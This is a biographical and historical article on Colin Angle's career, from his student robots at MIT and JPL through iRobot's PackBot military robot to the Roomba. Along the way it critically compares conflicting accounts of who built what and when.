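# Colin Angle: From MIT Robotics to iRobot Co-founder and CEO

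## The student robots: Genghis, Attila and a rover prototype at NASA

Colin Angle is an American roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, in 1990 and was its chief executive from 1997 to January 2024. The company had sold more than 40 million home robots by 2022 (The Boston Globe, 2022). At its height it had nearly 70% of the world market for robot vacuums, according to the host of the podcast *How I Built This*, who interviewed Angle (transcript in StationLM's *iRobot*, 2026).

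Angle, born in 1967, entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. MIT had no robotics degree, and he told Stuff that he designed his own major. He left with a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a master's in computer science. Between his junior and senior years, he went with a fraternity friend who was applying for a summer job at Rodney Brooks's robot laboratory. The applicants got a blank sheet of paper to list what they had built, and Angle was still writing after an hour. Brooks asked him to make a wheeled robot called Seymour open doors. Robot arms were rare and difficult, so Angle put a candy machine on Seymour to reward anyone who opened the door for it. Angle told this story himself on the podcast nearly forty years later.

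### The problem in Brooks's laboratory

In the early 1980s, most researchers split a mobile robot's control system into three parts. The first turned sensor data into an internal model of the world, the second used the model to plan a series of actions, and the third carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the problems with this design from the standpoint of an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step had an unexpected result, the robot went on to the next step even though the plan no longer fit the situation. Gat called this "running researcher syndrome" because somebody had to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

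The model itself caused trouble. Brooks explained in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that every sensor reading contains noise, and a program that updates a map must match new noisy readings against a map made from old ones. If the robot has moved in between, it is also uncertain how the two sets of readings line up. Shakey, a planning robot of the late 1960s, coped because its builders had arranged its surroundings so that only a few kinds of situation could arise.

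Brooks's answer was behavior-based robotics, which builds a robot's behavior from many simple links between sensing and acting, without a detailed internal model of the world. His particular method, the subsumption architecture, adds layers of simple control units one at a time, and newer layers can override older ones. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) gives the example of Allen, the laboratory's first robot. Allen's bottom layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which kept it from hitting things. The second layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, and the third steered toward distant places, while the bottom layer continued to avoid obstacles.

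This approach has a drawback. Gat pointed out that sonar can bounce off a wall at an angle and return no echo, and a robot that stores nothing has no record of the wall it detected a moment earlier.

### Genghis

In July 1988 JPL held a workshop on very small spacecraft, and Brooks's group responded by building a six-legged walking robot, Genghis. Angle had just joined Brooks's laboratory. Brooks and Flynn reported that the robot took twelve weeks from first idea to completion, with two people doing most of the building and debugging.

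*A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis as about 35 cm long, with a leg span of 25 cm and a weight of about a kilogram. Each rigid leg had two model-airplane motors, one to swing it back and forth and one to raise and lower it. The robot had rough force sensing on all twelve motors, two front whiskers, two tilt sensors for pitch and roll, and six infrared sensors that responded to warm moving bodies. Four 8-bit processors ran the robot, with about one kilobyte of working memory between them. On the podcast, Angle recalled a single 8-bit processor with 256 bytes of memory, which would be right for one of the four.

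The control units were "augmented finite state machines". A finite state machine is always in one of a small number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks added timers and registers, which hold numbers. When a message arrives in a register or a timer runs out, the machine can change state or send a message. Wires connected the machines to one another, to the sensors and to the motors.

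A new machine gains control by tapping into an existing wire. It can inhibit the wire, which blocks the messages on it, or suppress it, which replaces those messages with its own. Either effect lasts two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so the new machine has to keep sending messages to maintain it. When it stops, the older behavior resumes automatically.

Brooks built the network in eight layers. The totals below follow from his description of each one.

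| Layer | Machines added | Total | New sensing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 12 | 12 | None |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | None |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Force on the lifting motors |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Force on the swing motors |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Whiskers |
| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Pitch inclinometer |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Infrared sensors |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Direction of infrared activity |

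Standing takes two machines per leg, each holding one motor at a set position. The starting values put the robot in a standing position as soon as the power comes on.

Walking comes from a handful of reflexes, without any plan for where a foot should go. On each leg, one machine pushes the leg down whenever it is up, and another swings it forward whenever it is up. A machine shared by all the legs adds up the six swing angles, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and sends every leg a small correction until the sum is zero. When one leg swings forward, its swing machine suppresses the correction to that leg, but the others move back a little, and because their feet are on the ground, the body moves forward. Each leg also has a machine that lifts it when triggered, and another shared machine sends the triggers. Triggering three legs at once every 1.2 seconds produces an alternating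 tripod gait, and triggering a different leg every 0.4 seconds produces a ripple from back to front.

With these 32 machines the robot could walk, but it pitched and rolled badly on obstacles. A leg that comes down on a rock has to tilt the whole body to reach its set position, which increases the load on its motor. The force-balancing machines raise the leg when the load gets too high. According to a Slashdot review of Brooks's later book, one balance machine does nothing below a force of 7 and reduces the force by three above 11.

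The next two layers raise the legs higher on the following step if a leg has met resistance while swinging forward or a whisker has touched something. Pitch stabilization then corrects a fault in force balancing. When the body tips steeply, the legs at one end carry most of the weight, so their balance machines lift them, and the robot sags further. Two new machines detect the steep pitch and inhibit those balance machines.

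Genghis needed only three more machines to follow a person. Two of them hold back the walking triggers until the infrared sensors detect movement, so Genghis stands still until somebody walks by. The third, the 57th in all, shortens the backward stroke of the legs on the side where the movement is, which turns the robot that way and lets it follow a slow walker.

Brooks measured the effect of the balancing layers on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 cm high, recording inclinometer readings for 12 seconds. The standard deviation of pitch, which captures how much the robot rocked from front to back, fell from 3.592 to 2.325 with force balancing and to 1.921 with pitch stabilization, a total drop of nearly half. The standard deviation of roll fell from 0.624 to 0.451 with force balancing and barely changed, to 0.458, with pitch stabilization, as expected from a layer that acts only on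 pitch.

The tests were small and the instruments crude. The four-bit inclinometer had only sixteen possible readings, spread over about 35 degrees. Brooks did not say how many runs he made or whether the leg-lifting and whisker layers were on when pitch reached 1.921. But the direction of the result is clear enough, and he got it without altering any of the layers underneath.

In the acknowledgments of his paper on Genghis, Brooks wrote that Angle did "much of the processor design and most of the electrical fabrication", and that Grinnell More did most of the mechanical design and fabrication. He thanked five other people for advice and help. Brooks was the paper's only author, and the control network that made Genghis famous was his. Angle described his role similarly in PBS's *Colin Angle*, where he called Genghis the favorite robot he had personally built, "i.e. me soldering".

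MIT's catalogue lists Angle's *Genghis, a six legged autonomous walking robot* (1989) as a bachelor's thesis, with Brooks as advisor. Biographies often get this wrong. For example, NGMF's *Colin Angle*, from the 2014 Nikkei Global Management Forum, says his master's thesis "produced Genghis". His master's thesis, *Design of an artificial creature* (1991), also under Brooks, was about a much more complicated machine.

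### Attila

Genghis was built quickly, but its successor, Attila, was meant to be a real prototype for exploring planets. In 1989 Brooks and Flynn were already describing Attila as a 1.3 kg walker that would climb rocks a metre high and travel at about three kilometres an hour. It would walk for half an hour on batteries, then spend four and a half hours recharging from solar cells.

The robot became heavier as the group built it. *Small planetary rovers* (Angle and Brooks, 1990) gave its weight as 1.6 kg and listed 24 actuators, more than 150 sensors and 11 onboard computers. The fullest account of the design is *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, the 1993 master's thesis of Ferrell, a later student who programmed Attila's duplicate, Hannibal. She put Hannibal's weight at about 6 pounds (2.7 kg), roughly double the original target. Hannibal took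 its power from an external supply.

Ferrell credited several of the design arguments to Angle, including the case for building small. A structure's strength grows with its cross-section while its weight grows with its volume, so a small robot can be both strong and light. She took another argument from his paper with Brooks, about the robot's "spine", a motor that turned all six legs together to keep them vertical on a slope. This meant that the load on each leg motor did not depend on how steep the slope was.

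Attila was much harder to program than Genghis. Brooks wrote that his group noticed many of the issues in his *Challenges* paper while trying to program Attila. He concluded that a choice in any one part of a robot, such as the type of sensor, has large effects on the other parts, and that it is dangerous to study intelligence apart from the body it controls.

Ferrell ran into a more practical version of the same difficulty. She called having many sensors and actuators "a double edged sword", because each one gave the robot a new ability but could also break. Sensors drifted or sent false readings, and she had to write separate processes to detect failures and work around them. Her controller ran about 1,500 simple processes, compared with 57 machines on Genghis. With it, Hannibal walked over rough ground and tolerated a range of hardware failures. The layered approach could therefore scale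 up to a complex robot, but it lost most of the simplicity that had made Genghis so striking.

### Tooth

Angle also spent the summer of 1989 at JPL. The laboratory was then planning a Mars rover up to 8 feet long and half a ton in weight, for a mission that would cost as much as $10 billion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Honey, They've Shrunk the Rover* (1998). David Miller, a recent arrival in JPL's artificial intelligence section, thought most of that bulk was unnecessary. He argued in *The Real-Time Control of Planetary Rovers Through Behavior Modification* (1991) that a rover that maps its surroundings and checks every move in advance needs a lot of computing, which requires a large vehicle given the limited electronics fit for space. Behavior-based control needs far less computing, so the rover can be smaller.

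Miller hired Angle for the summer, and the result was Tooth, a small robot on a model-car chassis. It cost under $500 in parts and $5,000 in labor. Angle told the magazine that his only constraint was a limit of $50 per part, "so it could all come out of petty cash". The KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Tooth* lists Angle, Gat, John Loch and Miller among the people who built and programmed the robot.

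Tooth measured 30 by 20 cm and had two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up in a gripper and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. (The magazine credited this task to Genghis, which had no gripper.) The task was a much simplified version of a Mars sample-return mission. Tooth could run only on flat surfaces and collect only "rocks" that looked like foam cups wrapped in black tape and weighed about the same.

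Tooth was very dependable within those limits. Gat wrote that Tooth and a later outdoor robot ran many dozens of trials without failing, whereas Herbert, an MIT robot that fetched soda cans, had no flawless run on record. Gat had worked on Tooth himself, but he acknowledged that Herbert's task was much more ambitious.

Tooth's software also departed from Brooks's method. Its higher layers passed advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their output. Gat thought its main weakness was that the program had to be rewritten to give the robot a different task.

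### From Tooth to Sojourner

Sojourner, the six-wheeled rover that landed on Mars in 1997, came out of JPL's Rocky series of prototypes. Their bodies were developed independently of Tooth. Howard Eisen, an engineer who had come to JPL from MIT, found that a one-eighth-scale model of the giant rover climbed better than expected. Don Bickler then invented a six-wheeled chassis that distributed weight and traction evenly across its wheels.

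Tooth contributed the control system. MIT Technology Review describes Miller's team as joining Tooth's electronic "brain" to the body of Rocky 3, and Gat confirms that the two robots used the same control method. The KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Rocky* lists Miller, Gat, Loch, Rajiv Desai and Bob Ivlev as the people who fitted Rocky 3 with its sensors, electronics, arm and controls. Rocky 3 could drive dozens of meters on its own, find soft soil, scoop some up and bring it back to a mock lander. JPL Robotics' *Tooth and Rocky* (1991) preserves a video in which JPL presented both robots as alternatives to larger Mars rovers.

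Rocky 4 was a lighter version built to survive a launch. By 1993 it was the baseline design for a planned Mars mission, according to *Behavior control for planetary exploration* (Gat, Behar and colleagues, 1993). JPL Robotics' *Rocky 4 (circa 1992)* (2006) attributes the decision to create Sojourner to Rocky 4's field demonstration. Miller's group then lost control of the project. Under Brian Wilcox, JPL spent five more years making the rover reliable enough for Mars, and it went back to established command technology instead of full autonomy. The KISS Institute calls Sojourner a "direct descendant" of the Rocky robots but a less capable one.

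The NGMF biography instead dates this work to iRobot's first years and credits Angle and his own team with several behavior-controlled NASA rovers that "led to" Sojourner. The Boston Globe's list of his career milestones makes nearly the same claim under 1997. The date is wrong for Tooth, which Angle worked on in 1989, the year before iRobot existed. The team was Miller's, and Angle was a student on a summer job. The plural "rovers" is also doubtful. The KISS Institute's account of the Rocky series does not mention Angle, and *Behavior control for robotic exploration of planetary surfaces* (Gat, Desai and colleagues, 1994), JPL's main journal paper on its behavior-controlled robots, does not list him as an author.

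"Led to" is fair if it means that Tooth helped persuade JPL that a small, cheap rover could do useful work, but misleading if it suggests that Angle designed Sojourner's immediate predecessors, which he has not always claimed. In a film for PBS, he said Tooth led to a next generation of robots, called Rocky, in which he "wasn't involved", and that he followed Sojourner's arrival on Mars on television and the internet.

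## The young company and its military robot, PackBot

When Sojourner reached Mars in 1997, Angle had been president of IS Robotics, the company that became iRobot, for almost five years. He founded it with Brooks and Helen Greiner. It was incorporated in California in August 1990, according to iRobot's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares.

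The three founders told their story in Eng's *iRobot: From R2-D2 to practical robots* (2014). Brooks mentioned that he was thinking of starting a robot company, and Angle said he would join. They recruited Greiner, a friend of Angle's from MIT who had also worked at JPL. She had already started a company, California Cybernetics, to sell technology from JPL. Brooks recalled that Angle did the electrical work and Greiner the mechanical work, while he did the software.

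According to Dinger's company history, *iRobot Corporation*, Greiner wrote the grant and project proposals. Brooks and Angle paid the first bills with their credit cards, and the company operated out of Angle's apartment in Somerville, Massachusetts, while he finished his master's degree. He and Greiner worked 18-hour days for $30,000 a year. They bought parts at RadioShack and occasionally went back to MIT's machine shop to make their own.

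According to the company's filings, Angle joined the board in October 1992 and became president that November, at 25, a post that Brooks had held before him. He became chief executive in June 1997, when Greiner took over as president. Dinger places this earlier, writing that Angle "soon took over as chief executive" at 22. According to MIT Solve's *Colin M. Angle*, he added the title of chairman in October 2008. The company's letters to shareholders fit that date: Greiner signed as chairman in iRobot's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2008), and Angle did so a year later. Greiner's recollection, in Eng's article, that she stepped down as executive chairman in 2011 must therefore be wrong.

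The company became iRobot in 2000. Angle told Eng that the name came from "Internet-connected robot", while Dinger traces it to Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot*.

### A rover on the Moon

The founders' first business plan was to land a rover on the Moon and sell the film rights. In *Iterate Again*, a chapter in a book for entrepreneurs, Angle wrote that they got surprisingly far. They built a robot called Grendel, which was flight-tested at Edwards Air Force Base in California on a very small spacecraft nicknamed a "brilliant pebble". (Brilliant Pebbles was a US missile-defense program intended to put swarms of small interceptors into orbit.) NASA agreed to buy the mission's data, and the producer of *The Blues Brothers* joined the company's board.

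The mission never flew. A test at an air base falls far short of a Moon landing, and Angle is the only source for the details. Government programs paid for the work, so the company survived the failure.

Angle has since made larger claims for the plan. In a 2023 talk reported in *iRobot CEO Colin Angle Talks Roomba and Robots at Endicott* (Sweeney, 2023), he said that NASA took over the project, shut it down and used some of its technology when it added a rover to the 1997 Pathfinder mission. He went further in Xconomy's *IRobot's Colin Angle on the Home Run of Robotics (It's Not A.I.)* (2017), saying the plan led to Sojourner and to the later Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Grendel may have helped make the case for small rovers, but Sojourner came out of JPL's Rocky series, so there is little reason to treat Grendel as its ancestor.

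### Living from one project to the next

In 1991 the company began selling a version of Genghis, the six-legged robot from Angle's student days. According to Dinger, it sold about 60 a year, mostly to universities, at $3,000 each, which comes to roughly $180,000 a year. Angle told Eng that research laboratories paid half the price of a robot in advance, and the founders ordered parts from whichever suppliers had not yet cut off their credit.

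JPL paid for further work on Genghis while NASA was deciding whether its Mars robots should walk or roll. NASA chose wheels, but IS Robotics got laboratory equipment it badly needed. In 1992 the Japanese government provided $500,000 to develop medical robots smaller than a centimeter.

Angle said in the 2023 talk that for six and a half years the company never started a month with enough money in the bank to make payroll. It never missed a payday, which he credited to always having a plan B and a plan C. Greiner remembered those years similarly, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that a grant or project "would always somehow come through". The company did not raise venture capital until 1998, its eighth year, when the computer maker Acer and the investment bank First Albany invested $2.5 million.

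Much of the work was for companies far larger than IS Robotics. *Build A Rover, Send It To The Moon, Sell The Movie Rights*, Angle's essay for iRobot's thirtieth year, explains how he got them to pay for it. He looked for partners that had money and a way to reach customers but did not think of themselves as innovative. IS Robotics gave the partner complete control of the project, including the right to cancel at any time, so it could reasonably ask the partner to cover the costs as they arose. IS Robotics would make a profit only if a product succeeded. If the project failed, the partner had still bought some research cheaply.

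This kept the engineers employed, but a company that recovers only its costs cannot build up savings, which probably explains much of its trouble making payroll. Partners also left. The oil services company Baker Hughes paid for a wireless robot to travel down oil wells and make repairs, then dropped out, and its rival Halliburton took over the funding. Outside money did not always cover the costs, either. In 2002, according to the prospectus, the company's contract work brought in $7.2 million and cost $11.9 million.

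### Failed business models

Angle wrote in his essay that the company tried 14 business models before it found one that lasted. Among the failures, he listed robot toys as the third, industrial floor cleaning as the eighth and land mine clearance as the eleventh. This order is hard to match to the dates, because the company was working on underwater mines by 1993 and first approached a toymaker in 1996. The figure of 14 is probably a rough count.

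The toy work started with a prototype called IT, short for Interactive Technology, which had a face and could respond to people. IS Robotics showed it to the toymaker Hasbro in 1996, but its parts cost far too much for a child's doll. Two years later Hasbro began paying for a research team at IS Robotics. The team had plenty of ideas, including interactive board games and "intelligent" balls and bats, but struggled to keep costs down.

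A doll called My Real Baby did not reach the shops until 2000, at a price of $100. It laughed when a child tickled it, fell asleep when rocked and burped when patted on the back. The team had dropped a number of planned features to reach that price. The doll still cost more than its simpler competitors, sold poorly and soon disappeared from the market. Angle learned from the toys how to manufacture at scale. Brooks told Eng that he had spent a lot of time in China working out how to make things cheaply, which later helped to keep down the price of the Roomba.

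The company worked with Johnson Wax on robots for industrial floor cleaning and hoped to earn money by licensing the technology. The licensing business failed and the robots never reached the market, but Angle says the company learned how to clean floors from the project.

The essay presents these failures as necessary steps toward the Roomba. Angle was more critical of himself in Xconomy's *The iRobot Q&A* in 2012. He said that robotics had more technology than good business plans, and that the company would have progressed faster if he had understood business better in 1990. His view seems more convincing. The company learned from the doll, but it could have found out what parents would pay for one without years of development.

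### From a mechanical crab to PackBot

The company's military work began in 1993, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the Office of Naval Research gave it a $50,000 contract for a robot that could hunt for mines underwater. Waves and currents push vehicles around in shallow water, and legs seemed likely to cope better than wheels. The engineers studied how ghost crabs move underwater, and in 1996 the company introduced Ariel, a legged robot that could find and eliminate mines in the surf zone.

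Angle lists mine clearance as a failure because the company could not sell the robots. He wrote that the company learned from the work how to make robots navigate and cover large spaces. A mine-hunting robot must cover the whole area because any patch it misses may hold a mine.

In 1998 IS Robotics won a contract under another DARPA program, Tactical Mobile Robot. The research led to PackBot, a portable tracked robot for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Its first real use was searching the rubble of the World Trade Center after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Several months later, US forces sent PackBots into caves in Afghanistan to look for fighters and ammunition stores.

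### What PackBot does and what its operator does

PackBot drives on tracks like a small tank. It has flippers, short tracked arms that it can swing to climb stairs or right itself after a fall. The basic version, Scout, was less than 20 cm high and weighed 18 kg fully loaded, so one soldier could carry it. iRobot designed it to survive a ten-foot (3 m) drop onto concrete.

The versions on sale in 2005 shared this platform and cost between about $50,000 and $115,000. Scout carried cameras and lights and had five bays for extra equipment. Explorer had a head that could pan, tilt and rise, with night vision and audio. The bomb-disposal version, PackBot EOD (for "explosive ordnance disposal"), had an arm that reached six feet (1.8 m), so its operator could deal with a bomb from a safe distance. A patented firing circuit guarded against accidental detonation.

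The operator directs the robot with a joystick. While it drives, the robot avoids obstacles, keeps its motors from overheating and manages its fiber-optic cable on its own. iRobot based the software on Brooks's layered approach, but a soldier makes most of the decisions that Genghis's upper layers handled.

How much PackBot could do alone is less clear. iRobot told investors that its military robots could drive between set points and find their way around the outside of a building autonomously. Yet the prospectus also says the US Army was paying iRobot to develop "fully-autonomous" reconnaissance for PackBot, in a research project called Wayfarer. Wayfarer robots would scout a route, circle a group of buildings or follow a street, and return with maps and video. The project was started because a remote-controlled robot is useful only within communications range. Full autonomy was thus still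 a goal in 2005, and the PackBots already in the field are best thought of as remote-controlled machines that handled some details of driving themselves.

When the Army first took PackBot to Afghanistan, iRobot sent a technical program manager along. After missions, soldiers explained what had gone wrong and engineers changed the software. Sometimes the robot had the new software before its next mission. The soldiers' ideas also led to the Explorer version of PackBot.

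Roadside bombs in Iraq became the main source of demand for PackBot. Eng's article includes a photograph of a PackBot that the Army had sent to investigate a roadside bomb. The bomb exploded and destroyed the robot, which saved soldiers' lives, according to the caption. That is believable because a person would otherwise have had to approach the bomb. The prospectus also claims that PackBots in general have saved soldiers' lives, but it gives no number.

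### Sales and dependence on the government

In the three years to mid-2005, iRobot sold the US military more than 200 PackBots. It delivered 385 in 2006, bringing the total to more than 900 worldwide, according to iRobot's *Annual Report 2006* (2007). Revenue in the government and industrial division rose 60% that year. According to Sweeney's report of Angle's 2023 talk, "thousands of robots" went to Afghanistan in 2002, but that is far too many for that date. Robohub's *irobot sells off defense security division* (2016) reports that total deliveries eventually passed 6,000, counting PackBot and three other models.

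Angle ran the company during this growth, but he gave Greiner much of the credit for its military sales. He told Eng that Greiner built relationships with Pentagon decision-makers and won contracts that usually went to larger firms. Joseph Dyer, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the Naval Air Systems Command, ran the government division from September 2003.

The federal government accounted for 20.1% of iRobot's revenue in 2004 and 47.6% in the first half of 2005. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the change because sales of household robots are seasonal. The second half of the year had brought in as much as 73% of the company's consumer revenue, so government work made up a larger share of revenue in the first half. Angle told Eng that defense was "paying the bulk of the bills" for a time. This cannot have been true in 2004, when the Roomba brought in 73.8% of revenue, but it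 is plausible for the years before the Roomba sold well.

iRobot warned investors about the risks of government contracts. Federal agencies could cancel a contract at any time and for any reason. They could also let other firms use inventions that iRobot developed under some of its contracts, which could create competitors for its robots. One Army modernization program, Future Combat Systems, supplied 35.9% of the company's contract revenue in 2004. Government contracts also paid for about 42% of iRobot's research and development that year, and the company was generally free to use the results in its consumer products.

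### The sale of the military business

Demand for PackBots fell as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Xconomy's *IRobot Sells Defense Business to Focus on Connected Home Robots* dates the decline in military sales and the cuts in defense budgets to about 2012. By 2015, iRobot reported in its annual filing, home robots made up 91% of revenue.

On February 4, 2016, iRobot (2016) announced that it would sell its military business to Arlington Capital Partners, a private equity firm, for up to $45 million, part of which depended on the business reaching certain milestones. The sale closed on April 4, and the business became Endeavor Robotics. The final price was $24.5 million after adjustments for working capital and debt, according to iRobot's annual report for 2016. At 2005 prices, $24.5 million would have bought between 210 and 490 PackBots, compared with the 385 that iRobot delivered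 in 2006.

In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, Angle said the sale would "maximize shareholder value" by letting the company concentrate on its "much larger home segment". He added that iRobot had hired advisers in the spring of 2014 to review the future of the military business.

By that date, the investor Red Mountain Capital Partners had already been demanding the same thing. It disclosed a 5.1% stake in April 2015 and urged iRobot to focus exclusively on home robots. In July its managing partner, Willem Mesdag, complained in a letter to Angle that the company seemed to have done nothing to sell the military business. He also wanted it to buy back $100 million of its own shares. By December the dispute was in the news, in Leswing's *Activist Investor Pushes Robotics Company to Focus on Vacuum Cleaners* (2015).

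iRobot's *Proxy Statement* (2016) gives a detailed timeline of these events. The board decided to concentrate on home robots on February 12, 2014, some 14 months before Red Mountain's first public demand. It entered exclusive talks with a possible buyer in June 2015, but they failed. On November 24 it signed a letter of intent with Arlington. Mesdag had by then threatened to put up his own candidates for the board unless he got a seat, and he made the threat public a week later. Angle asked him several times to sign a confidentiality agreement so that the company could tell him about its plans, and Mesdag refused.

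iRobot wrote this timeline to persuade shareholders to vote against Red Mountain's candidates, so it had every reason to show that the sale was its own idea. Still, the dates are specific, and they make it unlikely that Red Mountain caused the sale. Its pressure may well have affected how quickly the company acted and what it did with the money. When iRobot announced the sale, it also expanded its share buybacks for 2016 to more than $100 million, close to what Mesdag had asked for. The proceeds from the military business went toward them.

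### Angle on robots in war

Angle has defended military robots as a way to keep people out of danger. In the 2017 interview with Xconomy, he said the company started making bomb-disposal robots because it was "a bad idea to have people doing this". In 2016, a few months after the sale, he called the work of protecting troops and first responders "very important and noble".

Bomb disposal is the easiest case for this argument, since the robot protects people without attacking anyone. But in its 2005 prospectus, issued while Angle was chief executive, iRobot also presented PackBot Explorer as a tool for "real-time targeting", which means helping other weapons hit their targets, and noted that the military's use of robots was expanding to include "attack functions". This described the market for investors and did not commit Angle to arming robots, but it shows that the company saw a future for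 military robots well beyond bomb disposal.

The prospectus also lists the political consequences of casualties among the military's reasons for wanting robots. If fear of casualties makes governments more reluctant to go to war, robots could weaken that restraint even as they save the soldiers they replace. Angle's argument about keeping people out of danger does not address this problem.

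## The Roomba and the public company built on it

The Roomba, which eventually let iRobot give up military work, was Joe Jones's idea. According to *Joe Jones* (Reese, 2015), Jones was working at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1988 when he realized that a small reactive robot could clean floors. He built a Lego version called Rug Warrior, with bump sensors and a carpet sweeper made from a bottle brush. In *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020), Jones recalled that it picked up simulated dirt at a demonstration but was not sturdy enough to clean his apartment.

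Jones took the idea for a floor-cleaning robot to his next employer, Denning Mobile Robotics, where he and a colleague showed the whole company a proof of concept called RoboBroom. Ten days later, Denning fired them both. IS Robotics hired Jones in February 1992 as its first full-time employee. His new colleagues liked the idea, but the company could not afford to develop it until 1999, when it had about 20 employees.

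That summer, Jones and Paul Sandin wrote a proposal for a cheap robot called DustPuppy. Management gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. They built a crude machine that moved a cleaning mechanism around the floor, mostly without getting stuck.

Angle funded the Roomba project and kept it going for three years at a company that had very little to spare. He did not invent the robot, although PBS introduces him as the roboticist "who invented the Roomba". In a 2018 interview with The Verge, he said that employees' ideas drove the program, and he recalled offering his employees some resources and telling them, "Show me what you can do." In 2019 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that people had been asking him for years when he was going to clean their floors, while he had other ideas that he thought were better.

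### Building a robot for $200

The team wanted to sell the robot for about $200. The Swedish manufacturer Electrolux charged about 2,000 euros for its own robot vacuum, the Trilobite.

Angle had learned from the company's toy work how to think about such a low price. His early robots were made of aluminum, and their cost depended on the hours spent milling their parts. He told Fridman that once a company molds plastic parts in large numbers, it can estimate a robot's cost by weighing it.

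Power was a harder problem. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied a Roomba-sized battery in a minute. Jones and Sandin instead used a carpet sweeper, a rotating brush that needs very little power. It cleans less deeply than a vacuum, but they reasoned that a robot could make up for this by working longer and more often.

A few months before the launch, a focus group liked the robot until the facilitator mentioned that it had no vacuum. The participants then halved the price they would pay. The project manager decided that the Roomba must have a vacuum "even if it does nothing". Jones had about three watts to power it. He made the air inlet very narrow, so that a much smaller volume of air moved as fast as in a normal vacuum, and the vacuum did help with the cleaning.

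Two weeks before the team had to freeze the design, the latest prototype ran over some test dirt and left it where it was. Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched the brush from underneath. He saw the bristles flick dirt in all directions, with some bouncing back onto the floor, instead of carrying it around to the bin as he had assumed. He extended the cover behind the brush to give the brush a second chance to pick up this dirt.

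Then the Roomba's software became too large for the robot's memory. According to *Hitting the Books* (Liu, 2022), Angle phoned Rodney Brooks, who was about to board a flight across the Pacific. Brooks spent the flight rewriting the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and this made the software 30% smaller.

### Cleaning a room without a map

People often advised Jones to have the robot remember where it had been and not go there again. But a robot can do that only if it knows where it is, and around 2000 the sensors for this would have added more than $1,000 to the cost. (Liu mentions a single camera on the first Roomba, but it had none.)

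The Roomba therefore used behavior-based control, like Genghis. Jones explains the principle with two behaviors. Cruise always tells the motors to drive forward. Escape does nothing until the bumper hits something, then turns the robot away from the side of the collision. When both send commands at once, a piece of code called an arbiter selects Escape's command because Escape has higher priority. The robot's body also helped, because a round robot with its drive wheels on the diameter can always turn on the spot to get away from an obstacle.

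The finished robot had dozens of behaviors. It started by spiraling outward, which covers open floor efficiently. After it hit something, it switched between bouncing off obstacles in new directions and following a wall for a while, which cleaned the edges of the room. Drop sensors on its underside shone infrared light at the floor, and if no reflection came back, the robot treated the spot as the top of a staircase and turned away. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, an iRobot patent, covers this way of combining modes. Liu credits the original patent to Jones and Mark Chiappetta, another of the Roomba's creators.

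An idealized calculation with assumed figures shows how well random motion can work. Suppose the robot cleans a path 0.2 m wide at 0.3 m/s, or 0.06 square meters per second. If it never crossed its own path, it would finish an empty 20-square-meter room in about 333 seconds, or 5.6 minutes. A robot that moves at random keeps returning to places it has already cleaned. If each small patch it sweeps is equally likely to lie anywhere in the room, regardless of where the earlier patches were, the share of floor still untouched after *n* periods of 5.6 minutes is e^-n. That is 37% after one period, 14% after two and 5%, or about one square meter, after three, which take nearly 17 minutes.

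Coverage is slower in real rooms, because furniture gets in the way and each stretch of the robot's path begins where the last one ended. But a Roomba works unattended, so the extra time matters little to its owner. After three periods, the robot has also passed over the average spot three times, which helps when each pass cleans only lightly.

### The mine-hunting story

Angle traces this method of covering a floor to the company's mine-hunting robots. iRobot also said in ASK Magazine's *No Stone Unturned* (2013) that its home robots division had used mine-hunting algorithms for the Roomba. Liu, who interviewed Angle, says that the company developed its spiral navigation while working on mines.

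Jones does not mention mines in his essay. He says the robot moved randomly because its price was too low to cover a way of tracking its position. He had also built Rug Warrior by 1989, four years before the company's first mine contract.

His silence is weak evidence, because he was writing a short essay for general readers and also left out the spirals. Both accounts can be true if the spirals and some experience of covering an area completely came from the mine work, and the basic design came from Jones. Angle's version is misleading only if it suggests that iRobot put a finished military algorithm in a vacuum cleaner.

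### The launch and the Pepsi commercial

The Roomba went on sale in September 2002. It got good press and sold well at first, with the novelty chain Brookstone as a sales partner. iRobot spent heavily on inventory for the following year, but then sales slowed. According to Liu, thousands of Roombas sat unsold in warehouses after Black Friday in 2003.

Angle credits the recovery to a Pepsi commercial in which the comedian Dave Chappelle teases a round robot vacuum with his drink and the robot eats his pants. Angle told PBS that at a morning meeting in the week after Thanksgiving, the head of direct sales asked why sales had tripled the day before, and an engineer said he had seen the commercial. The robot was not a Roomba, but Angle thought the commercial "did make robot vacuum cleaners real" to a huge audience.

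Angle did not tell PBS which year sales jumped. A summary of his later podcast interview on StationLM dates the jump to 2004, but 2003 fits the company's accounts better. iRobot lost $7.4 million in 2003 and made a small profit in 2004. When it changed its accounting in early 2004, it also booked $5.7 million of revenue from robots that it had shipped before the end of 2003 but that shops had not yet sold.

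The commercial's effect on sales is harder to determine. Angle also told PBS, "We hadn't done any ads", yet Adweek describes a 15-second television spot in which a Roomba sucks up pine needles under a Christmas tree. The article is undated, so the spot may have run in another year. If it ran in 2003, iRobot's own advertising deserves some of the credit. The timing may also have helped, since most gifts sell well in the week after Thanksgiving.

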